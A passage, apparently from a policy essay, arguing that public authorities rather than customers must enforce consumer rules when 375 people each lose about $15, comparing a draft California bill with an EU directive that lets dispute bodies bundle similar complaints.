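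That leaves public authorities, because the customers have too little at stake. The June version of California's bill didn't let them sue under it, and even if it had, none of the 375 people who lost about $15 each would have gone to court. The EU's directive partly addresses this by letting dispute bodies bundle similar cases and having them exchange information with consumer authorities about practices that cause repeated complaints. Together, the 375 claims would be worth $5,625, but only if all those customers complained. An authority that can demand and sample a company's records doesn't have to wait for complaints.
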